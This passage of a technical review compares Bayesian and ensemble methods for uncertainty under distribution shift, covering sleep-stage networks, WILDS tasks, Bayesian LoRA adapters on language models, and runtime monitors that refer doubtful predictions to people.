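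With U-Sleep, MultiSWAG scored 2.2 points higher than the MAP solution on familiar mice and 6.5 points higher on the shifted cohorts. The shift lowered the MAP solution's score by 13.7 points and MultiSWAG's by 9.4. The opposite happened with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) on CIFAR-10, where the average scored higher than a single network on clean images but dropped more under corruption.

The average log probability of the correct stage on shifted recordings also improved, from −0.481 for the single U-Sleep network to −0.299 for the deep ensemble. This corresponds to a typical probability of about 74% instead of 62%. Sørensen and colleagues also tried temperature scaling, which rescales a network's confidence by one constant fitted on familiar data, but it reached only −0.460, so simply lowering the network's confidence doesn't achieve the same improvement.

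The gains were smaller with CNN-GRU. Under shift, the ensemble added 2.6 points, while MultiSWA added only 0.6, despite being one of the best methods on familiar recordings. Its score also fell more under shift (14.2 points) than the MAP solution's did (13.4).

The Laplace approximation made no difference at the precision reported, probably because there was so much training data. Curvature adds up over the training labels, and with 3.5 million of them, the last layer's weights can hardly vary.

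These figures are quite uncertain. Sørensen and colleagues trained each single-network method five times. For U-Sleep under shift, the 95% intervals for the MAP solution (76.0 ± 4.4) and MultiSWAG (82.5 ± 0.8) don't overlap, but for CNN-GRU, the intervals for the MAP solution (77.1 ± 3.2) and the ensemble (79.7 ± 0.7) do. Sørensen and colleagues warn that the ensembles' intervals probably understate the variability, because the 100 ensembles used to calculate them were drawn from the same pool of 20 networks and share many members.

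The intervals show how much the scores would vary if someone retrained the networks and tested them on the same 50 recordings, but not how much they would vary with different animals. Cohorts A and B have four recordings each, yet each cohort counts as much in the average as the 28 recordings of narcoleptic mice.

### Better detection without better referral

Sørensen and colleagues then tested whether the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely they spread over the three stages, could identify the shifted recordings. They averaged entropy over each recording, about 21,600 windows, which makes the task easier than flagging a single odd window. For the shifted cohorts, they also computed the AURC, which measures how well entropy would select doubtful windows to refer to a person. A higher AUROC and a lower AURC are better.

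| Method | U-Sleep AUROC | U-Sleep AURC | CNN-GRU AUROC | CNN-GRU AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 0.72 | 0.054 | 0.75 | 0.055 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 0.72 | 0.054 | 0.75 | 0.055 |
| SWA | 0.80 | 0.049 | 0.84 | 0.064 |
| SWAG | 0.82 | 0.041 | 0.83 | 0.052 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.81 | 0.027 | 0.81 | 0.036 |
| MultiSWA | 0.83 | 0.028 | 0.85 | 0.055 |
| MultiSWAG | 0.83 | 0.026 | 0.84 | 0.048 |

For U-Sleep, MultiSWAG improves every measure, raising the AUROC from 0.72 to 0.83 and halving the AURC. Because detection and referral improve together here, readers can't tell from this half of the table alone that they are different things.

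The results differ for the CNN-GRU, where MultiSWA is the best detector of shifted recordings but has an AURC of 0.055, the same as the MAP solution. The deep ensemble is worse at detection but much better at referral. Using a single SWA network raises detection from 0.75 to 0.84 but slightly worsens the AURC, from 0.055 ± 0.017 to 0.064 ± 0.025, although these intervals are wide.

The detection score improves if a network becomes less certain about shifted recordings overall, but the referral score improves only if the added uncertainty falls on the windows the network gets wrong. MultiSWA was more uncertain than the ensemble on shifted recordings, but its uncertainty was less useful for identifying its errors. Its mean entropy rose from 0.15 on familiar recordings to 0.33 on shifted ones, while the ensemble's rose from 0.14 to 0.28.

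The ensemble leads partly because it makes fewer mistakes. The rescaled area introduced earlier, where 0 is a perfect ordering and 1 a random one, removes this effect. A rough calculation from the average error rates gives 0.36 for the MAP solution, 0.34 for MultiSWA and 0.25 for the ensemble, so the ensemble also ranks its mistakes better than the other two.

Two older sleep-scoring programs, neither of them Bayesian, show the same pattern more clearly. Somnotate combines a linear classifier with a model of how sleep stages follow one another. With an AUROC of 0.86, it detected shifted recordings better than every version of U-Sleep and CNN-GRU, but it had the lowest macro F1 on them (72.1%). Spindle, which combines a convolutional network with a similar model of stages, was the best detector, with an AUROC of 0.88. Its macro F1 was respectable at 79.6%, but its probabilities were poor,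 with an average log probability of −0.676.

Success at detecting one kind of unusual input didn't carry over to another, either. The labellers of cohorts A to D had marked windows spoiled by artefacts, such as interference in the signal. The single U-Sleep network was on average more certain about these windows than about clean ones, with an AUROC of 0.44, and Spindle scored only 0.40. SGLD raised U-Sleep's AUROC to 0.66, and MultiSWA raised CNN-GRU's from 0.54 to 0.71. Averaging didn't consistently help detect windows where the two labellers disagreed, and the AUROC stayed between 0.71 and 0.77 for every method.

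Splitting the entropy into its two parts helped less than the theory might suggest. If disagreement between plausible networks reveals an unfamiliar input, epistemic uncertainty should detect shifted recordings better than total entropy does. For MultiSWA on U-Sleep, epistemic uncertainty scored 0.85 and total entropy 0.83, but for MultiSWAG the scores were 0.81 and 0.83. Epistemic uncertainty also predicted disagreement between the two people poorly, since that disagreement comes more from ambiguous signals than from gaps in what the network has learned.

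### Camera traps, satellites and product reviews

One task from one field can't show how general these gains are. Seligmann, Becker and colleagues (2023) had already run a wider comparison in *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, using six tasks from WILDS, a public collection of datasets with natural shifts. For five of the tasks, they fine-tuned networks pre-trained on other data.

Each task is scored on cases where the model does poorly. For satellite images, the score is the accuracy in the worst of five world regions. Online comments are grouped by the demographic groups they mention, and the score is the accuracy on the worst group. For product reviews, it is the accuracy for the reviewer at the tenth percentile. All figures in the table are percentages on the shifted test data. The variational method treats only the last layer as uncertain.

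| Task | What is new | MAP | Deep ensemble | MultiSWAG | Variational |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals in camera traps (macro F1) | Camera locations | 28.0 | 31.2 | 33.7 | 28.2 |
| Land use from satellites | Years | 31.0 | 34.2 | 33.8 | 30.6 |
| Genetic treatments of cells | Experimental batches | 8.3 | 12.2 | 12.6 | 3.8 |
| Toxic comments | Worst group | 42.0 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 53.7 |
| Stars in product reviews | Reviewers | 45.3 | 45.3 | 44.3 | 52.7 |

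Averaging separately trained networks helped on all three image-classification tasks, and replacing each network with a SWAG approximation added little or nothing. Results were similar on the sixth task, estimating wealth in African regions from satellite images, but the intervals are too wide to support a conclusion. The correlation with the true values was 0.487 ± 0.074 for one network and 0.520 ± 0.075 for an ensemble.

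Ensembles gained nothing on the two text tasks. Seligmann and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning is the cause, because all the members start from the same pre-trained language model and may end up in the same region of weights. That can't be the whole explanation, because their image ensembles worked even though those members also shared a pre-trained model and differed at the start only in a new last layer. Both text tasks used the same small language model, DistilBERT, so the failure may be specific to that model.

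Variational inference did best on text and worst on the cell images, where it labelled fewer than half as many correctly as the ordinary network did. The Laplace approximation's results varied just as much. It improved calibration on the camera-trap images, but on the satellite images it lowered accuracy in the worst region from 31% to 21%, and in the sleep study it had no effect.

To measure whether a model is overconfident or underconfident, Seligmann and colleagues dropped the absolute value from the expected calibration error. The resulting signed error (sECE) is overall accuracy minus mean confidence, however the predictions are binned, so a negative value means overconfidence. On the camera-trap images, the single network was right 70.8% of the time and had an sECE of −0.140, so its mean confidence was about 85%. The ensemble was right 75.2% of the time with a mean confidence of about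 77%.

Errors in opposite directions can cancel in this measure, so a badly calibrated model could score zero. Seligmann and colleagues found that this rarely happened, because most models were either overconfident or underconfident almost everywhere. They also reported the ordinary calibration error.

The sign of the calibration error matters because ensembling usually made models less confident, which is an improvement only if they were too confident before. On clean CIFAR-10 images, a deep ensemble was almost perfectly calibrated (0.003), while MultiSWAG was underconfident by about ten percentage points (0.099). On the product reviews, the variational method was over seven percentage points more accurate than the ordinary network for the tenth-percentile reviewer, but across all reviewers it was more than twice as overconfident (−0.154 against −0.067). An operator using its confidence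 to decide which reviews to check would have had a worse estimate of the error rate.

Seligmann and colleagues set aside a seventh dataset, of tissue images, because batch normalisation caused most of the accuracy loss on images that looked unlike the training images. It rescaled the new images' signals with averages from the training images. When they computed the averages from the test images instead, the accuracy gap disappeared. Both sleep networks also use batch normalisation, so a similar correction might recover some of their lost accuracy without averaging over weights.

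### Why the HMC result still stands

None of the methods in the sleep study or the WILDS evaluation samples the exact posterior, so their results don't refute the finding that accurate Bayesian averages are fragile. The methods that did best most consistently on sleep recordings and natural images average separately trained solutions. These solutions have small weights in directions that the training data don't constrain, so they avoid the damage that the exact average suffers there. SGLD is harder to explain because it is meant to sample the posterior, yet it beat the single network here, as it had on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. In the sleep study, it started at the MAP solution and ran for about 85 passes through the training data. Sørensen and colleagues discarded the first third of the run and averaged 30 of the saved networks, and they don't claim that the chain had converged. The HMC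 run on CIFAR-10 took over 60 million passes. A chain as short as the one in the sleep study may not have moved far along the directions that the data don't constrain.

The priors also differed. Sørensen and colleagues chose the prior variance that gave the sleep networks the best macro F1 on familiar mice, about 0.0003 for CNN-GRU and 0.0001 for U-Sleep. The HMC study used 0.2. If 100 inputs that had always been zero rose to 1, random weights from the CNN-GRU prior would add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.17 to a neuron's total, compared with 4.5 under the HMC prior. Batch normalisation rescales these totals, so the comparison is only suggestive, but even an exact average might do less damage under such a narrow prior.

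Approximate methods can also outperform ordinary networks under the same corruption that hurts HMC. *Bayesian 3D Steerable CNNs* (Keripale, Thiagarajan and Ghosh, 2026) reports that a variational network for recognising 3D shapes beat its ordinary counterpart by up to 6.17% under added Gaussian noise.

Seligmann and colleagues made a more direct comparison by testing their methods against the original HMC samples on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. The last column gives the total variation distance from HMC's predictions at the highest corruption intensity, where 0 means identical probabilities.

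| Method | Accuracy, clean | Accuracy, highest intensity | Distance from HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP | 92.5% | 68.9% | 0.390 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 92.4% | 69.0% | 0.380 |
| Deep ensemble | 94.4% | 73.3% | 0.310 |
| SWAG | 92.1% | 69.6% | 0.277 |
| MultiSWAG | 94.0% | 72.8% | 0.228 |
| HMC | 90.3% | 59.2% | 0 |

HMC again loses the most accuracy. An ordinary network reached only 83.4% on clean images in the HMC study, so Seligmann and colleagues must have trained theirs under more favourable conditions, and the accuracies aren't strictly comparable. MultiSWAG is much closer to HMC than the deep ensemble is, yet it is almost as accurate under heavy corruption. Across all 15 methods tested, the correlation between distance from HMC and accuracy at this intensity is about −0.02. Being closer to HMC therefore makes little difference to accuracy under heavy corruption, at least over the range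 that practical methods cover.

### How far to trust the rankings

The ranking of the methods is much less certain than the benefit of averaging, because it changed with the network even though the recordings and labels were the same. In macro F1 under shift, variational gradient descent came last on U-Sleep, below even the MAP solution, but second on CNN-GRU, while MultiSWA did almost the reverse.

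Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Rankings in Bayesian Deep Learning Evaluation*, measured this instability directly on small regression problems. They drew 50 random training sets of each size, from 30 to 500 examples, and trained six methods on every one. Their main score, the continuous ranked probability score, compares the whole predicted distribution with the observed value, and lower is better. They modelled the score of method $m$ on training set $i$ as

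$$y_{m,i}\sim\mathcal N(\mu_m+\gamma_i,\ \sigma_m^2)$$

where $\mu_m$ is the method's true average score, $\gamma_i$ is a shift shared by all methods on that training set, and $\sigma_m$ is the method's own variability. From this they computed the probability that one method is truly better than another. The table gives it for dropout against a deep ensemble. Values near 1 favour dropout, and values near 0 favour the ensemble.

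| Training examples | Synthetic | Energy use of buildings | Strength of concrete | Kin8nm | Yacht resistance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.13 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.02 | 0.45 | 1.00 | – |
| 500 | 1.00 | – | 0.95 | 1.00 | – |

On the building data, dropout is almost certainly better than the ensemble with 50 examples and almost certainly worse with 200. On the yacht data, the ensemble is better at every size. A test on one dataset at one size could therefore favor either method.

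Zhan and colleagues also separate two questions that are easy to confuse. With 50 synthetic examples, the probability that dropout has the better average score is 1.000, but a single new experiment would show it ahead only 72% of the time. To be visible in 80% of new experiments, a true difference has to reach

$$\text{MDD}=0.84\,\sqrt{\text{Var}(\mu_A-\mu_B)+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2}$$

which they call the minimum detectable difference. Here it was 0.021, and the observed difference was 0.015.

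Their warning applies only loosely to the sleep study. They tested small networks on regression with hundreds of examples at most, and they leave open whether the warning holds for classification or larger networks. The sleep study had millions of labels but few retrained networks and test cohorts.

If the published intervals reflect roughly Gaussian variation, a newly trained MultiSWAG would beat a newly trained single U-Sleep network on these cohorts about 95% of the time. It would beat a new deep ensemble, which trails it by 0.4 points, only about two-thirds of the time, and probably less often because the ensembles' intervals are too narrow.

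Retraining can't show what would happen in a sixth laboratory. The best available hint is how steady the ranks were across cohorts. Sørensen and colleagues ranked 24 models by log probability within each shifted cohort and averaged the ranks over cohorts and networks. MultiSWAG averaged 4.7, the deep ensemble 6.2 and the MAP solution 18.1. One lucky cohort could easily explain the 1.5 places between MultiSWAG and the ensemble, but is unlikely to explain the roughly twelve between the ensemble and MAP. The deep ensemble is therefore a reasonable default, though it takes ten times as much training as one network. SWAG needs less computation, adding only about a tenth to the training of a single network, and it improved macro F1 under shift by 3.2 points for U-Sleep and 1.7 for CNN-GRU.

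## Fine-tuned language models tested on other exam subjects

A deep ensemble of small sleep networks is practical to train, but few operators could train ten language models with billions of weights each. Researchers therefore keep almost the whole model fixed and apply Bayesian methods to a small added part. They usually train on one subject and test on multiple-choice exams in others. Each question still has a correct answer among the options, so these exams mostly test prediction under covariate shift.

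The Bayesian versions are much better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuned models but hardly more accurate, and a far simpler correction achieves most of the same improvement in calibration.

### Low-rank adaptation

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a specific task. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps each pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices:

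$$W=W_0+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

Here $A$ has only $r$ rows, $B$ has only $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a square matrix with 3,584 rows and columns, ordinary training would adjust about 12.8 million weights, while LoRA with $r=8$ adjusts 57,344. $B$ starts at zero, so the model initially behaves exactly as it did before. The added matrices are called an adapter.

The Bayesian versions put a posterior on the adapter, $\Delta=(A,B)$, and average over it:

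$$p(y\mid x,\mathcal{D})=\int p(y\mid x,W_0,\Delta)\,p(\Delta\mid\mathcal{D})\,d\Delta$$

One way to approximate this posterior is the Laplace approximation from the sleep study, which here fits a Gaussian around the finished adapter. For each new question, the method treats the answer scores as a linear function of the adapter's weights, so the scores also get a Gaussian distribution, with covariance

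$$\Lambda=J\,\Sigma\,J^\top$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the adapter's weights and $J$ records how strongly each score responds to each weight on that question. Suppose that there are two possible answers and their scores differ by 2. The ordinary model is then 88% confident. If the difference has a variance of 4, averaging lowers the confidence to about 78%.

Other methods learn the distribution during training. BLoB (Bayesian LoRA by backpropagation) gives every weight in $A$ its own mean and variance and maximises

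$$\mathbb{E}_q\bigl[\log p(\mathcal{D}\mid W)\bigr]-\beta\,\text{KL}\bigl(q(A)\,\|\,p(A)\bigr)$$

The first term rewards fitting the data, and the second penalises a distribution $q$ that is far from the prior. Researchers tune $\beta$, so the resulting $q$ isn't necessarily the closest match to the true posterior.

Samplawski, Cobb and colleagues (2025) proposed a smaller version called ScalaBL in *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models*. It multiplies each of the $r$ signals passing from $A$ to $B$ by a random number, much like the node-based networks described earlier. For a model with 7 billion weights, ScalaBL adds 912 parameters to LoRA, while BLoB adds about 1.6 million.

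### From school science to law and medicine

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) makes both $A$ and $B$ random. For each, it draws a 9 × 9 random matrix, expands it to full size with learned projections and adds noise. A normalising flow, which is a learned transformation, lets the small matrix follow a more complicated distribution than a Gaussian. Training takes 23% longer than with ordinary LoRA.

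They fine-tuned the 2023 language model Llama-2-7B on OpenBookQA (OBQA), a set of about 5,000 elementary science questions. They then tested it on ARC, another set of school science questions, and on four subject areas from MMLU, a large collection of exams. The checkpoint ensemble in the table averages versions of the model saved during a single training run, so it is weaker than a deep ensemble. Each cell gives accuracy in percent, expected calibration error in percentage points, and negative log-likelihood. Lower is better for the last two.

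| Test questions | Ordinary LoRA (MAP) | Checkpoint ensemble | Laplace | Bayesian-LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OBQA (familiar) | 77.7 / 9.8 / 0.71 | 78.2 / 4.7 / 0.65 | 78.1 / 3.5 / 0.62 | 81.6 / 5.7 / 0.49 |
| ARC, easy | 77.7 / 15.8 / 1.04 | 77.4 / 12.1 / 0.80 | 78.5 / 3.1 / 0.62 | 78.9 / 5.2 / 0.80 |
| ARC, challenge | 67.9 / 22.2 / 1.30 | 67.9 / 17.7 / 1.03 | 69.2 / 5.5 / 0.85 | 69.5 / 8.1 / 0.82 |
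| Computer science | 42.0 / 34.2 / 1.90 | 41.1 / 29.1 / 1.55 | 45.1 / 14.5 / 1.26 | 46.3 / 11.1 / 1.22 |
| Engineering | 41.2 / 38.4 / 2.19 | 38.7 / 32.5 / 1.72 | 39.1 / 12.8 / 1.27 | 37.5 / 20.4 / 1.26 |
| Law | 37.4 / 35.2 / 2.12 | 37.7 / 32.1 / 1.94 | 37.3 / 23.9 / 1.68 | 37.9 / 16.5 / 1.42 |
| Health | 48.3 / 34.2 / 2.09 | 48.2 / 29.0 / 1.74 | 49.1 / 17.6 / 1.35 | 50.6 / 12.9 / 1.20 |

Averaged over the four MMLU areas, Bayesian-LoRA was only 0.9 points more accurate than ordinary LoRA, but its calibration error was 15.2, compared with 35.5 for ordinary LoRA. Ordinary LoRA was badly overconfident. On law, its mean confidence was roughly 73%, but it was right 37% of the time.

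A model that gave each of four options a probability of 25% would have a negative log-likelihood of 1.39. Ordinary LoRA does worse than this equal guessing in all four areas. Bayesian-LoRA beats 1.39 in three areas but not in law.

Lin and colleagues also tested whether the randomness itself matters. When they shrank it almost to nothing and removed the flow, accuracy on OBQA fell to 77.8% and the calibration error rose to 9.8, about the same as with ordinary LoRA. With randomness but no flow, accuracy was 79.0% and the calibration error was 5.8. The randomness therefore accounts for nearly all of the improvement in calibration, while most of the gain in accuracy depends on the flow. They tested this only on familiar questions.

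### The engineering result

Engineering is an exception to the trend. The Laplace version has a calibration error of 12.8, compared with 20.4 for Bayesian-LoRA, which is also the least accurate of the four methods. However, the two have almost the same log-likelihood, so the Laplace version's probabilities aren't better on every measure.

Lin and colleagues suggest that corrections made after training amount to a fixed rescaling, which becomes inaccurate under a large shift, while uncertainty learned during training remains more reliable. The engineering result doesn't fit this explanation. The explanation also describes the Laplace method poorly, because $\Lambda$ differs for each question.

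Chance may explain part of the result, since "engineering" here is a single exam in electrical engineering. The same comparison includes temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's answer scores by one constant and so shouldn't change which answer scores highest. Yet its listed accuracy on engineering is 44.4%, compared with 41.2% for the ordinary model, presumably because the two figures come from different runs or settings. If differences of three points can arise that way, Bayesian-LoRA's loss of 3.7 points on engineering and its gain of 4.3 on computer science are both hard to interpret.

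### How much a single constant achieves

Temperature scaling, which uses no posterior, lowered the average calibration error in the four MMLU areas from 35.5 to 18.2, about 85% of the reduction that Bayesian-LoRA achieved.

In two other studies, the gains were also mainly in calibration. Samplawski and colleagues fine-tuned the newer Qwen2.5-7B on OBQA and tested it on chemistry and physics from MMLU. In chemistry, accuracy was 53.5% for the MAP adapter, 53.3% for an ensemble of three separately trained adapters, 54.7% for BLoB and 52.6% for ScalaBL. Calibration error was 22.9 for MAP, 19.5 for the ensemble, and between 16 and 17 for BLoB and ScalaBL. The Laplace version had the lowest calibration error, 14.3, but its accuracy was only 48.8%. With only about 100 questions per subject, an accuracy near 53% has a standard error of about five points, so the test can't reliably detect small differences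 in accuracy.

In the broadest comparison, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (*Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, 2026) fine-tuned five sizes of Qwen3 on OBQA and tested nine methods on five MMLU subjects. The table shows results for the model with 8 billion weights, averaged over the subjects. The ensemble has ten separately trained adapters.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Negative log-likelihood |
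|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA, no weight decay | 67.6% | 21.8 | 1.24 |
| The same with temperature scaling | 67.6% | 12.6 | 0.77 |
| Deep ensemble | 68.2% | 19.2 | 1.08 |
| Laplace | 66.9% | 11.4 | 0.81 |
| BLoB | 68.3% | 14.9 | 0.89 |
| ScalaBL | 68.6% | 14.1 | 0.80 |

Temperature scaling has the best average log-likelihood of all nine methods for this model and for those with 4 and 14 billion weights. ScalaBL is slightly ahead of it on the two smallest models, and BLoB only on the smallest. But temperature scaling needs extra labelled data, in this case 500 OBQA questions that the adapter wasn't trained on.

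In the sleep study, by contrast, temperature scaling gave little of the improvement that a deep ensemble did. The sleep networks were trained separately from scratch, whereas adapters share one pretrained model, so they probably make many of the same mistakes. That leaves overconfidence as the main thing to correct.

Bayesian adapters are more useful when training data are scarce. On Winogrande, a test of common sense, Samplawski and colleagues trained the 8-billion-weight model on 160 examples and got a negative log-likelihood of 3.03 with ordinary LoRA and 0.72 with BLoB. With 10,234 examples, both methods got about 0.36. On MNIST, by contrast, the nearly exact average did worst relative to an ordinary network on the smallest training sets. A pretrained model already encodes a great deal about language, so an adapter has much less to learn from its few examples than a network trained from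 scratch.

### Tests that depend less on what the model already knows

Samplawski and colleagues consider fine-tuning on OBQA and testing on MMLU a poor test of robustness, because the scores mostly reflect what the model learned in pretraining. Their results support this. With the ordinary adapter, average accuracy on the five subjects rose from 40% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 73% for the largest. Changing the method on the 8-billion-weight model changed average accuracy by less than two points.

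They therefore added a task in which the model works out the output of a logic circuit. They trained the model on circuits written as formulas and tested it on the same kind of problem drawn as diagrams, or the other way round. On this task, the choice of method can affect accuracy a great deal, but not consistently. When the 8-billion-weight model was trained on formulas and tested on diagrams, BLoB scored 74.0% and ordinary LoRA 64.5%, although BLoB was worse calibrated. In the other direction, BLoB's accuracy was 14 points higher than ordinary LoRA's on the 4-billion-weight model but 12 points lower on the 1.7-billion-weight model.

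They also added Gaussian noise to radiology images and asked a vision-language model yes-or-no questions about them. Accuracy fell sharply for every method as the noise increased. Under the heaviest noise, ordinary adapters stayed confident in their wrong answers, while BLoB, ScalaBL and the Laplace version were much less certain. Temperature scaling was again competitive.

### Detection with adapters

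*Bayesian-LoRA* and the two studies by Samplawski and colleagues measure accuracy, calibration and likelihood, but not how well the adapters detect unfamiliar inputs. They therefore can't show whether detection and accuracy diverge in language models as they did on CIFAR-10.

A few other studies do test detection. *Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (2026) uses the mutual information between the prediction and the adapter's weights to tell one task's text from another's. The AUROC was 0.79 to 0.81 when the familiar task was judging sentiment and the unfamiliar texts were news stories, and 0.83 to 0.90 when news was the familiar task. The comparison omits the MAP adapter, which has no posterior and so no mutual information. The MAP adapter's confidence could still have been used as a detector, and without that result it is unclear how much the posterior improves detection.

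*Bayesian Fine-tuning in Projected Subspaces* (2026) includes ordinary adapters in its comparison. The best detector combined Bayesian learning with an adapter restricted to a smaller space of weights. Applying SWAG to a standard LoRA adapter raised uncertainty but gave weaker detection. The restriction improved detection through aleatoric uncertainty rather than through disagreement between weight settings, which the original argument for Bayesian detection relied on.

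*Bayesian Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) puts the uncertainty in the part of a model that chooses which subnetworks to use. It treats OBQA questions as familiar, and ARC, law and medicine questions as unfamiliar inputs to detect. A perfect detector would therefore flag every ARC question, including the easy ones that Bayesian-LoRA answered almost as accurately as OBQA. Flagging law questions makes more sense, since Bayesian-LoRA got 62% of them wrong.

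### Uncertainty about the adapter only

The formula for the average treats the pretrained weights $W_0$ as known exactly. In Lin and colleagues' model, the distribution covers the 4.9 million trainable parameters but not the about 7 billion pretrained weights. If the pretrained model has learned an outdated legal rule, it will probably repeat that rule with every sampled adapter, because the adapters were trained only on school science. Disagreement among the adapters reflects the uncertainty about their parameters that remains after training on 5,000 science questions, which may have little to do with gaps in the model's legal knowledge.

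The "shifted" subjects also aren't necessarily new to the model, because its pretraining text may have covered law and medicine at length and even included some of the exam questions. Lin and colleagues note that pretrained models are often reasonably well calibrated and that fine-tuning makes them overconfident. A method could therefore do well on these tests just by limiting the overconfidence that fine-tuning causes. Testing the original model on the same subjects would help show whether this explains the results, but Lin and colleagues don't include that model in their comparison under shift.

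The most important thing missing is a near-exact posterior for comparison. On CIFAR-10, approximate methods did well under shift even though HMC did badly, and the same could be true of adapters. The matrix $A$ multiplies the model's internal signals, and science questions may leave some combinations of those signals almost constant. The exact posterior would then stay almost as wide as the prior along those directions, as with the unused pixels in MNIST, and a legal question might activate them. ScalaBL can't represent that spread, because its only random quantities are the $r$ multipliers in each adapted layer.

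Lin and colleagues call full Bayesian inference infeasible at this scale. Sampling only the adapter would involve far fewer weights, but each step would still need a pass through the whole language model for every training question. With the 70,248 steps per sample used for CIFAR-10, one HMC sample for OBQA would take about 350 million passes through the model.

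## Runtime monitors: catching wrong predictions or catching unusual inputs

Operators already use uncertainty scores, most of them far from exact, to decide which of a deployed model's predictions to act on. A runtime monitor applies these scores while the model is in use, and blocks doubtful predictions or refers them to a person.

Many researchers evaluate monitors by how well they flag unusual inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that monitors should instead be evaluated by how well they stop wrong predictions, because that is their purpose.

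### Inputs outside a model's scope

They define the scope of a model $f$ as the set of inputs that it labels correctly:

$$\mathcal{D}_f=\{x : f(x)=\Omega(x)\}$$

Here $\Omega(x)$ is the true label. Every other input is out-of-model-scope (OMS), and a perfect monitor rejects exactly these inputs. The scope depends on the model, so retraining changes which inputs the monitor should reject.

This definition avoids having to decide how much change makes an input unusual. When Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 images by factors of 2, 3 and 4, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. No factor is an obvious threshold for calling the images out-of-distribution (OOD), but each prediction is either right or wrong.

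Even a perfect OOD detector makes mistakes under this definition, because it rejects shifted inputs that the model gets right and accepts familiar inputs that the model gets wrong. *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation* (2024) reports examples of both in networks that outline organs and tumours on medical scans.

Guérin and colleagues measured how much these mistakes matter. They used networks of two designs, trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, and paired each dataset with nine unusual ones, for a total of 54 scenarios. Three of the nine contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial images, which are altered slightly to cause errors. The team then used each image's known origin to simulate a perfect OOD detector.

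On new classes, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most scenarios. It missed more on altered and adversarial images, and also rejected many correct predictions.

The 7% figure depends heavily on the mix of images. If a classifier with 93% accuracy on familiar images receives 10,000 of them and 10,000 images from new classes, it makes 700 errors on the first group and 10,000 on the second, so a perfect OOD detector catches 93% of the errors. If only 100 of 10,000 images come from new classes, the classifier makes 693 errors on familiar images and 100 on new ones, and the same detector catches 13%. Unusual inputs are probably much rarer in most applications than in these tests, so the tests may make OOD detection look more useful than it is.

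### A stream of 1,000 inputs

An invented example shows how a model's accuracy and its monitor work together. Of 1,000 inputs, 900 are ordinary and 100 are shifted. The model gets 5% of the ordinary inputs wrong. The monitor flags 80% of the shifted inputs and 10% of the ordinary ones, whether or not the prediction is correct. A person handles every flagged input.

The table compares two models that differ only in their accuracy on shifted inputs. Their accuracies, 44% and 69%, are those of the Bayesian model average (BMA) and the MAP solution on heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images.

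| | 44% accuracy on shifted inputs | 69% accuracy on shifted inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before monitoring | 101 | 76 |
| Inputs referred | 170 | 170 |
| Errors caught | 49.3 | 29.3 |
| Errors that escape on ordinary inputs | 40.5 | 40.5 |
| Errors that escape on shifted inputs | 11.2 | 6.2 |
| All errors that escape | 51.7 | 46.7 |
| Correct answers needlessly referred | 120.7 | 140.7 |

A 25-point gap in accuracy changes the number of escaped errors by only five, because only 20 shifted inputs get past the monitor. Most of the escaped errors are on ordinary inputs, and even a perfect OOD detector would let 45 errors through.

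The number of errors caught is a misleading measure because it is higher for the worse model, which makes more errors to catch. The monitor also needlessly refers more correct answers from the better model, because that model answers more shifted inputs correctly and the monitor does not take this into account.

In general, let $s$ be the share of inputs that have shifted, $e_0$ and $e_1$ the error rates on ordinary and shifted inputs, and $f_0$ and $f_1$ the shares that the monitor flags. If flagging doesn't depend on correctness, the number of escaped errors among $N$ inputs is

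$$E=N\bigl[(1-s)(1-f_0)\,e_0+s\,(1-f_1)\,e_1\bigr]$$

and the number of referrals is

$$R=N\bigl[(1-s)f_0+s f_1\bigr]$$

A detection benchmark measures only $f_0$ and $f_1$. A designer also needs the two error rates, an estimate of $s$, and the relative costs of a referral and an error. In the example, the monitor makes 3.4 referrals for each error it catches with the worse model and 5.8 with the better one. If people always correct the errors referred to them, the monitor is worth using with the better model only if an error costs more than 5.8 times as much as a referral. On ordinary inputs alone, the monitor makes 20 referrals per error caught, no better than choosing inputs at random.

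Real monitors do better than this if they flag wrong answers more often than right ones. The formula must then use the flagging rate among errors instead of the rate among all inputs. Measuring the rate among errors requires checking the model's answers.

### Why detection scores pick the wrong monitor

Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on their 54 scenarios and found that the rankings for detecting OOD images differed from the rankings for catching errors, so the choice of test matters. One monitor, Outside-the-Box, draws boxes around the training images' features and rejects any image whose features fall outside them. It caught the largest share of errors but was not the best at flagging OOD images.

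*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) shows more clearly where the rankings change. It evaluates monitors by AURC, where lower is better. The table compares two scores on vision transformers, a type of image network, pretrained on ImageNet.

| Test images | Highest class probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer slides, shifted | 0.063 | 0.095 |
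| Wildlife camera traps, shifted | 0.071 | 0.170 |
| CIFAR-10, corrupted | 0.010 | 0.016 |
| CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 as new classes | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| House numbers, with some digits new | 0.147 | 0.124 |

The Mahalanobis distance, a method designed for OOD detection, outperformed the model's own class probabilities on new classes but did worse on every shift where the correct label was still one the model could predict. No published method in the study consistently beat the class probabilities.

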